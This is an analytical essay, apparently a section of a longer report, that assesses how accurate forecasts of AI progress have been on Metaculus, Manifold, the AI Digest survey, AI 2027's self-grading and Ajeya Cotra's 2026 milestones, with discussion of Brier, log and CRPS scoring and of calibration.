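On prediction markets, traders use real money (Kalshi and Polymarket) or play money (Manifold) to buy shares that pay a fixed amount, say $1, if an event happens. Someone who puts the chance at 60% and sees a price of 40 cents expects to gain 20 cents a share, and her buying pushes the price up. Traders who stake the most therefore have the most influence on the price. One well-informed trader can move it a long way, but so can a rich and mistaken one, until others bet against him.

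Metaculus users stake nothing on their forecasts. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists their incentives as leaderboards, tournament prizes and the wish to be right. Markets also give traders a reason to remove inconsistencies. If shares in three mutually exclusive outcomes together cost $1.20, a trader can sell all three and pay out at most $1. Metaculus' community predictions for three such outcomes don't have to add up to 100%.

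Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reports a comparison by Nikos Bosse of 64 questions that appeared on both Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus had the better average Brier score (0.084 against 0.107) and was ahead on 48 of the questions. The comparison wasn't specific to AI, and it can't show whether Metaculus did better because of how it combines forecasts or because its forecasters knew more.

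### Three analyses of Metaculus' AI questions

The earliest analysis dates from July 2021. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, scored a set of AI questions it had commissioned from Metaculus four years earlier. Metaculus published its own analysis the same year, in response to a claim that its AI forecasts were close to random.

| | 2021 analysis | Open Philanthropy | Metaculus |
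|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions | 41 yes-or-no, 16 numeric, 7 dates | 69 from a prize tournament | 64 yes-or-no, 88 numeric or date |
| Forecast scored | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Both |
| When | A quarter of the way through the question's life | When the question closed | Average over the question's life |
| Main scores | Brier 0.2027 on yes-or-no questions | Log score 0.701 (higher is better) | Community: Brier 0.207, CRPS 0.096 |

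On yes-or-no questions in the 2021 analysis, the community's probabilities implied that between 17 and 18 of the 41 events would happen, but only 11 did. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, a total that low would occur about 2.5% of the time. However, the community's Brier score of 0.2027 almost equalled the 0.2032 expected if its probabilities had been exactly right, which suggests almost no overconfidence.

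The Brier score did not reveal this bias because two effects cancelled out. Events happened less often than the community forecast, which made the score better than expected for events it thought unlikely and worse for those it thought likely. Someone who knew in advance that 11 of the 41 events would happen, and gave each a 27% chance, would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community.

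The 16 numeric questions gave a very different result. The community's middle 50% ranges should have contained about eight of the answers, but they contained two. A calibrated group would do that badly about 0.2% of the time if the questions were independent. Eight answers showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower, so the ranges were too narrow but not biased toward faster or slower progress. Both ranges that contained the answer were for the number of papers on a topic, which forecasters can predict fairly well by extending a trend. One miss was on the price of graphics chips, which bitcoin miners had driven up.

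The date questions illustrate the early-resolution bias described earlier. Seven of 41 had resolved, six of them before the community's median date, so the forecasters look too pessimistic about AI if only resolved questions are counted. But the community had given five of the 41 events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two had happened. With the open questions included, the forecasters look too optimistic, although the numbers are small.

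Open Philanthropy's questions came from the AI Progress tournament, which offered cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric and date questions on Metaculus. A flat forecast, which treats every answer in the range as equally likely, scores zero. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.701 means that forecasters typically gave the true answer about twice the probability density that a flat forecast would, and 2.17 means almost nine times.

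About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat a flat forecast, which gives every outcome the same probability. This result is better than it sounds, because even a perfect forecast can lose to a flat one. For example, a forecast that gives the correct probability to each of the eleven possible totals of two dice beats a flat forecast on only two-thirds of throws, since the other third produce one of the rarer totals.

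Open Philanthropy found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress in the tournament, because errors in different categories offset one another. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

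Open Philanthropy considered the explanation that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lagged, but was wary of it. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI, and some of the leading machines on the list didn't have graphics chips. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The overestimates are therefore weak evidence that forecasters expected too much of AI itself. The error on benchmarks is easier to interpret, and it is in the same direction as the errors on MATH and MMLU in the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament. But those contests covered much the same years, so a single burst of progress could have caused all of these errors.

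### Why the ranges scored badly

Metaculus' own figures for numeric and date questions look much better than Open Philanthropy's. The community's average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better, was 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat forecast. When Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the community did as badly as a flat forecast in less than 0.1% of the resamples.

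CRPS and the log score can disagree this much because only CRPS gives credit for being close. Suppose a forecaster answers a question on a scale from 0 to 1 with a bell curve centered on 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the answer turns out to be 0.55. Her CRPS is 0.044, about half the 0.086 that a flat forecast would get. But the answer is five standard deviations from her central estimate, so her log score (with natural logarithms) is −8.8, so far below the flat forecast's zero that a dozen good forecasts might not make up for it.

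A Metaculus researcher, replying to a comment on the platform's analysis, confirmed that overconfidence of this kind had hurt the community on its worst AI questions, and that extremising made it worse. This explains why the Metaculus Prediction beat the community on yes-or-no questions (0.182 against 0.207) but lost on the others, with a CRPS of 0.103 against 0.096. It also did worse on the log score, where higher is better, with 0.842 against 0.969. Open Philanthropy scored the Metaculus Prediction, so the average it found, 0.701, may be lower than the community's would have been.

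Open Philanthropy's results fit this explanation. When a forecast in its tournament was too optimistic, the true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th. In calibrated forecasts, true values fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

The three analyses are therefore compatible. Users' probabilities on yes-or-no questions were cautious enough to look calibrated, but their ranges for quantities were too narrow. This may be because an unsure person can answer a yes-or-no question with a probability near 50%, whereas giving a range requires judging how far off they might be, which people also do badly in the laboratory. The good result for yes-or-no questions is less certain than the bad result for ranges, because moderate overconfidence would be hard to detect with 41 or 64 linked questions and many probabilities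 near 50%.

Metaculus also concluded that forecasters had done better on numeric and date questions, where the community improved on an uninformed forecast by 44%, than on yes-or-no questions, where it improved by 17%. But a flat forecast, which treats every answer in the range as equally likely, is easy to beat when the range is very wide. One of Metaculus' best-known AI questions accepts answers from 2020 to 2200, so a forecaster gains a lot simply by expecting the event this century.

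### Harder questions or less skill

The claim that the forecasts were close to random came from *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, which reported a community Brier score of 0.237 on one category of AI questions and 0.126 on all subjects. Metaculus objected that this category left out many of its AI questions. Adding them improved the score to 0.207, which was still much worse than the score on all subjects.

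Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, tested whether AI questions are harder by applying a simple rule to every subject. The rule looks at earlier questions in the same category and forecasts

(1 + number that resolved yes) / (2 + number resolved).

If three of ten earlier questions had resolved yes, for example, the rule gives 4/12, or 33%. It needs no knowledge of the subject. These are the Brier scores over the life of each question:

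| Forecast | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Community prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.160 | 0.122 |

The rule did equally badly on AI and on everything else, so AI questions were no harder for somebody who knew only how similar questions had turned out. The community improved on the rule by about half across all subjects but by only 15% on AI. Grilo illustrates how small the AI improvement is by calculating that a forecaster would score 0.210 by giving a probability of 54% to every event that happened and 46% to every event that didn't.

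This still doesn't show that the community lacked skill. AI questions could be hard because the public knows so little. A forecaster can look up polls before an election, but the best evidence about next month's benchmark score may be inside a company. The simple rule wouldn't detect that kind of difficulty.

The Metaculus Prediction is a better guide because it used the same users' answers. It gave more weight to people with good records and extremised the combined forecast (moved it closer to 0% or 100%), which hardly changed the score across all subjects but improved it a great deal on AI. In Grilo's figures, the gap between AI and all subjects shrinks from 0.083 with the median to 0.038 with the Metaculus Prediction. The answers therefore contained useful information about AI that the median did not capture. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Metaculus' own analysis gave the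 Metaculus Prediction a score of 0.182 on AI questions, which would mean the gap shrank by only about a quarter.

Other evidence on forecasting skill is more limited. Before the AI Progress tournament, Metaculus had asked a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts about AI. Their average log score was 1.766, far above the tournament's 0.701, but they answered different questions, and only 11 of those were numeric. In the tournament, scores were no better on questions with more forecasters, perhaps because every question had at least 25. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus and might explain some of the gap between the tournament's scores and the site's average. However, Open Philanthropy found no sign that longer-range forecasts did worse.

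*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* also looked for signs that users were updating badly. On 33 AI questions, Brier scores were worse where the forecast had moved more than the gain in certainty could justify. But this was the only statistically significant correlation of the 17 tested on the AI questions, and chance alone would produce about one.

Forecasts on the AI questions probably fell short both because the median gave no extra weight to better-informed users, which is a failure of method, and because the public evidence was poor. The 64 questions are too few to show precisely how much each problem contributed.

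### Questions resolved since 2024

Most of the forecasts in these analyses were resolved before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. A few later questions show how forecasts changed as the events approached, although they are not a representative sample.

On Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the probability had been as low as 40% in 2022. By the time it jumped to 85%, one trader was calling the change in mood from a year earlier "pretty crazy". The market therefore strongly favored the correct outcome before the July 2025 result. The early probabilities are harder to judge because the title said "by 2025" instead of "by the end of 2025" until July 2024, and anyone who read only the title could have thought that the 2025 contest didn't count.

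Metaculus users, by contrast, were off by almost ten months in their forecast for the Informatics Olympiad. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* describes a much worse error by the site's professional forecasters, on whether any automated forecaster would finish in the top 100 of the site's Quarterly Cup in early 2025. At least one did, though the professionals had given this a 0.7% chance, while the automated forecasters had given it 81%.

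The professionals had noticed that two leading programs were in 277th and 299th place, and assumed they would stay there. The programs did not find their own rankings and simply predicted that AI would do well. They were right, partly because they lacked evidence that would have made most people doubtful. Metaculus chose this example for a list of the programs' biggest wins and losses, so it isn't typical of either group's forecasts.

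Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. The forecasters he covers, including himself, were mostly on panels rather than platforms, but his results suggest that people kept underestimating AI's benchmark scores after 2023. Todd had forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and was more optimistic than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. Forecasters in the AI Progress tournament had erred slightly in the other direction on economic indicators, though those indicators concerned share prices more than revenue.

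Automated forecasters now compete with people on these platforms. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that, as of May 2026, the best models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus' community prediction but were still far behind its professionals. In that summer's tournament, as noted earlier, the professionals' lead over the best programs was not statistically significant. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Cup covers many subjects, so these results don't show how well the programs forecast AI.

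### The "weakly general AI" question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users when someone would publicly announce a single unified AI system that met four conditions. The system must pass a demanding form of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must do well on the Winograd challenge, which tests whether it can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. It must score about 600 or more on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms.

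About 1,800 people have now answered, and their median date has changed a lot. It was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and 2036 by February 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). It then moved later, to 2042, before moving earlier, to January 2026. The next table shows more recent forecasts for this question and for a companion question about a full "general AI" system.

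| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI: median | Weakly general AI: middle 50% | General AI: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median date on Metaculus moved 14 months later. The expected wait grew from under 20 months to about 24, even as AI systems were quickly reaching the limits of difficult benchmarks. From October 2025 to June 2026, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the date for the more ambitious system moved four months earlier. Different people may have updated the two questions, but a general loss of confidence in AI would have delayed both dates.

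The conditions explain the difference better. A system has to meet all of them, so the probability of success by any date can't be higher than the probability of meeting the least likely condition by then. Once AI systems can easily pass the SAT and Winograd tests, further progress in mathematics or language doesn't bring the date forward. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) relayed a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that listed three of the four conditions as reportedly met, with only the Atari game remaining.

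That list credits GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with a weak version of the Turing test, but the question requires a single system to pass them all. The Turing test may not be settled either. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* (2023), an essay on the contest that supplied the standard, argues that this is the hardest condition because it is the only one involving people actively trying to make the system fail.

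The SAT condition has also become awkward because it allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Companies now train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which probably includes many more practice exams than that, and they rarely publish what they used. A newer model may therefore be much better at mathematics but harder to certify under the 2020 rule.

The obstacle for the Atari game may be a lack of interest. A company gains little from teaching its best language model a 1984 video game under these exact conditions, just as laboratories had little reason to pursue Angry Birds. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires learning in less than 30 minutes, had a median of July 2025. That date passed, and by November 2025 the median had moved nine months later, to April 2026.

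But the game can't be the whole explanation. In autumn 2025, forecasters expected AI to learn it by April 2026 but didn't expect weakly general AI until October 2027. The comparison is rough because the two questions set different standards for the game and only about 60 people had answered the one about learning speed. Still, the 18-month gap suggests that forecasters were also allowing for the other three conditions, or for the time before anybody would test one system on all four.

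Manifold traders could also bet on this milestone. When the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the median Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. By March 2025 the market price was 29%, and one trader said he was betting no because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet because the outcome depended on whether "industry experts" agreed that the milestone had been reached, and he considered such experts biased. The Metaculus question had stricter conditions and was still open in October 2026. Users who had expected weakly general AI by late 2025 or January 2026 were therefore too optimistic, even though forecasters had been underestimating progress on most benchmarks.

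The lower quartile of the October 2026 Metaculus forecast was 23 September, a date already a month in the past. Taken literally, this means users gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system had been announced by then and that Metaculus would eventually recognise it. Some may have believed this, while others may not have updated old forecasts. If Metaculus did rule that a system from September 2026 qualified, the early 2020 median would be more than 23 years too late and the June 2026 median almost two years too late.

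## One-year forecasts by people who expected fast progress

Most of the forecasters described so far underestimated how fast AI's benchmark scores would rise, so people who expect rapid progress might do better. A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI developments, helps to test this. Starting in late 2024, it asked 421 volunteers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It found them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, half of the volunteers expected HLMI by 2030, twelve years before the date in the latest survey of researchers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have "extremely bad" results such as human extinction. Most had worked on or studied AI, but usually for no more than five years.

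### The forecasts for the end of 2025

Seven of the questions had numerical answers. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, Cybench has tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld has simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Revenue is the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Public concern is the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

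| Question | Level shown to forecasters (after o3) | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low for OSWorld and 20 too low for Cybench. These errors don't lean clearly high or low, but five related benchmarks over one year are too little evidence to rule out a bias. On four of the five, the forecasts were far more accurate than assuming no change. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where repeating the score of OpenAI's new model o3 would have been only 9 points too low.

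Forecasters had reasons to expect higher scores on SWE-bench Verified, since laboratories compete hard on it and benchmark scores often climb quickly once they pass the midpoint. But all the models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of its problems, so a single model would have had to solve all of those and a few more to score 88%.

On Cybench, some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that does well in hacking contests looks dangerous. Others judged the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate from past scores. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and its Opus 4.5 model solved 32. The median forecast of 62% corresponds to about 24 tasks, so the miss of about 20 percentage points was a difference of about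 eight tasks.

Measurement problems also make the two nearly perfect forecasts less impressive. The RE-Bench result is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if someone had tested them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so forecasters had predicted scores on a somewhat different test.

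The 40% forecast for FrontierMath combines answers from two groups that erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The later respondents had also started from a high figure. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI's tests, which decided the final result, gave o3 at most about 18.7%.

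Forecasters could also give 80% ranges, and 111 to 149 of them gave valid ones on each question. The ranges contained the result 87% of the time for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath, 73% for public concern, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average is about 77%, close to the intended 80% and much better than the Metaculus community's record on numeric AI questions. But it covers only seven questions, and most respondents gave no valid range. Those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

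### Revenue and public concern

Even this unusually optimistic group expected only about half the revenue the companies earned. One reason was that the survey gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Using later information, Epoch AI puts the December total at about $6.4 billion.

The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been almost $22 billion, so the old starting figure could account for about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. Most of the remaining error came from expecting too little growth. Many people wrote that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew to about 4.8 times its earlier level.

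Some forecasters may also have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for 2025, which would be lower in a year of fast growth. Of 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the rest didn't say. Cotra misread the question this way and predicted about $17 billion, but she concluded that the mistake had made no difference because she had simply multiplied the figure supplied.

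The forecasters made the opposite error on public concern. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast was off by 1.4. Some forecasters expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading national issue. Epoch AI suspects that others picked round numbers such as 1% or 2%. The question was a poor measure of concern, because people can worry a lot about AI and still name the cost of living as the country's most important problem.

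### Why short and long timelines scored alike

Epoch AI compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with people who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second averaged 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2, so the gap was tiny. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

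People with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, which made their forecasts more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. Actual scores were above the median forecast on Cybench and OSWorld and below it on SWE-bench Verified.

People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected artificial general intelligence around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. An important difference is how much they think benchmark progress shows about the ability to do real jobs. A model that scores well on short, tidy programming problems may still struggle with a project that has millions of lines of code and no automatic way to check the quality of the work.

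The similar scores also make the survey weaker evidence for an HLMI date of 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) notes that a group with that median date was about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI will arrive then. But people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

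### What a company's risk rating can show

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models during 2025. OpenAI's policy at the time rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both rose. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it rose too. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, in April 2025, so that question had no answer.

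The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. Three questions about one company's decisions can't show much about forecasting skill. The biology question is also hard to interpret, for a separate reason.

One way for a model to reach "High" was to give "meaningfully improved assistance" that would enable someone with basic training in a relevant field to create such a threat. Epoch AI treats the new rating as evidence that models had reached this standard and that forecasters had underestimated their abilities. However, OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution. A cautious company raises its rating once it can't rule out a danger, possibly well before anyone shows that the danger exists. The rating resolves the survey question, but it doesn't measure how much a model helps someone with basic training.

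In a randomized trial published in 2026, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, access to AI made no significant difference on the main measure of success in laboratory biology. A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, and later models may help more. But the trial is more direct evidence about uplift than a company's rating, and unlike the virology test described earlier, it measured laboratory work.

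### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence within the year. The scenario includes numerical predictions for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other measures. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares those predictions with what happened and concludes that progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

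For each prediction, the group estimated a multiplier that equals 1 if events kept pace with the scenario. In a hypothetical example, the scenario has a score rising steadily from 40 to 60 points in ten months. If the real score is 52 after ten months, the multiplier is 0.6, because the scenario reached 52 after six months.

Progress was slowest on some of the measures most closely related to automating AI research. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the leading company in the scenario reached that valuation in June.

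The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The group got 58–66% when it combined the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories. Across all 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule.

Suppose all seven computing predictions had a multiplier of 1 and the other eight, spread over five categories, had 0.5. The average over predictions would be 0.73, but the average over the six categories would be 0.58. The AI Futures Project prefers to average over categories because it is most uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That is reasonable for predicting abilities, but someone asking how many of the scenario's numbers were right could equally use the higher average, the one over predictions.

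The scenario's forecast of time horizons, METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, is hard to score because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress in the 80% horizon ran at 0.66 times the pace shown by the line on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the underlying model that matched the scenario's dates. The second figure is a better test of the model, but strict scoring would use the first because the line on the graph was the forecast that readers saw in April 2025.

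The multiplier can also mislead when the authors were wrong about the starting point. They had assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research noticeably in early 2025, but lowered that estimate after METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Suppose a scenario says AI makes research 1.2 times as fast at the start of a year and 1.4 times as fast at the end, but the true figures are 1.0 and 1.2. AI's contribution grew by the predicted amount, yet the multiplier is zero because the true figure at the end of the year only matched the scenario's starting figure.

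The real multiplier for this speed-up was 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors wrote that the line had shifted down but kept a similar slope, so the figure did not mean that progress had been only 17% as fast as expected. The AI Futures Project told another reader that the grade was "arguably" unfairly harsh. The scenario's authors were still wrong about how useful AI was when they published.

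### Later revisions and the problem of self-grading

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate in August 2026 to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. The change doesn't cleanly measure acceleration, because the AI Futures Project had also changed the list of predictions. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which progress had been slow, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. It also began to estimate the speed-up from AI separately for public and internal models.

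Some of the scenario's predictions for mid-2026 were wrong. It predicted that the Chinese government would be merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a high priority, but its authors thought they would have heard if this had happened. It also predicted that the leading company would be secure against major criminal hackers, but the authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not. Their largest numerical error was on the public salience of AI, the same measure that the AI Digest forecasters overestimated.

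*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecast again in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The update calculated that, on those figures, AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. In August, the model had put the probability of an effect this large by November below 4%, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the co-author who expected the fastest progress. If METR's estimate is right, progress over those three months was faster than even people well known for expecting rapid progress had thought likely.

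METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. At the low end, AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2. The size of the revision also raises doubts about the measurements. In August, the speed-up from AI had one of the lowest multipliers of any measure in the scenario, but by November it was apparently months ahead. It may have grown very quickly in between, but the August estimate may also have been too low, or METR's later estimate too high.

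After METR's report, the AI Futures forecasters all expected that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of this below 50%. He also argues that many forecasters who revised their dates after the report had failed to take earlier evidence seriously, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress.

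*AI 2027* was graded by its own writers, who had considerable freedom. They chose the measures and the averaging method, and they had to estimate some of the results. For example, they judged that no leading company had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's, but they described their uncertainty as extremely wide. The descriptive predictions were easier to satisfy than the numerical ones. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would update models "frequently", and a reader objected that it never said how often. The writers graded most of the descriptive predictions as on pace, while acknowledging that some were already true at publication.

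They also appear to have graded themselves honestly. Their first grade showed progress falling short of their own scenario, they disclosed the mistake in the graph, and they released a spreadsheet with every estimate. Anyone can check the results for revenue and SWE-bench Verified. So the February estimate of 65% is believable as a rough figure, but an independent grader could have reached a noticeably different one.

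Progress slower than the scenario's also doesn't show that the authors' personal forecasts were too early. The scenario has a superhuman programmer in March 2027, but Lifland's own median forecast was 2030 when he helped write it. The scenario gives single values without ranges, so it can't be used to test whether its authors were overconfident.

The group's staff did well in the AI Digest survey, where the forecasts did come with probabilities. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. These rankings cover only the staff who agreed to share their names. Lifland kept his entry anonymous because he decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method.

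### Ranges too narrow to agree

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, found a way to detect overconfidence before any results were in. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he invited readers to answer about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers were asked to give the probability of an event for half of the questions and, for the rest, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

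In one question, readers forecast what share of the other entrants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them, although readers could have given a range of 0 to 100%, which was certain to contain the answer. Carlini (2025) reports the same overconfidence across all the questions in *AI forecasting retrospective*.

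For example, suppose three people give 90% ranges of 10–30, 40–60 and 70–90. At least two of them must be wrong whatever the result is, because no answer can fall inside more than one range. If all three were calibrated, their ranges would contain the answer nine times in ten on average over many questions, which can't happen if the ranges keep failing to overlap.

The method shows that a group was overconfident on average, but not which members were. A reader who gave wide ranges may have been well calibrated. It also doesn't show whether the group expected too much or too little of AI. Carlini had graded none of the questions when he published this analysis in February 2025, and their target years are still ahead. His evidence is therefore about disagreement among readers, while the AI Digest figures compare ranges with results.

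AI Digest's forecasters may have given better ranges because they were forecasting only one year ahead. They also saw the current level of each measure, which gave everyone the same starting point. Carlini's questions reached up to five years further, and over that time small differences in expected growth lead to very different answers.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reviewed her forecasts for 2025. Her forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low for revenue. She then published forecasts for December 2026, all still open. The Epoch Capabilities Index in this table combines scores from many benchmarks.

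| Measure | Level when she forecast | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not given |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI annualised revenue | $30.5bn | $110bn | $60bn to $300bn |
| Share naming technology as the top US problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

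By early March she thought her time-horizon forecast was clearly too low. That forecast may also be hard to resolve, because METR needed new tasks to measure a 24-hour horizon accurately. Revenue was heading towards or above her median. Todd reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

Cotra also named two tasks in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has her assessment of all ten as of 13 August:

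| Field | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | Birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film | Not done, but close | Festival-standard film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Designing games | Two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Ten-hour text adventure as good as a respected one | Not done |
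| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Paper fit for a leading journal | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad ruling is the clearest, since several AI systems got full marks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play, and another Anthropic model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. The mathematics paper is ambiguous. AI had settled more than a dozen real open questions, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain its work well enough to write the paper alone. She considered the task done "in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the forecast.

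Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. She counted two of the ten tasks as done, one as probably done and two as uncertain. Her probabilities implied that AI would achieve between three and four by mid-August if each task was equally likely to be achieved in any month of the year, so the count alone doesn't support her conclusion. It would suggest faster progress if she had expected most successes late in the year, when models would be better. The mathematics result is stronger evidence, because she had thought it unlikely at any time in 2026.

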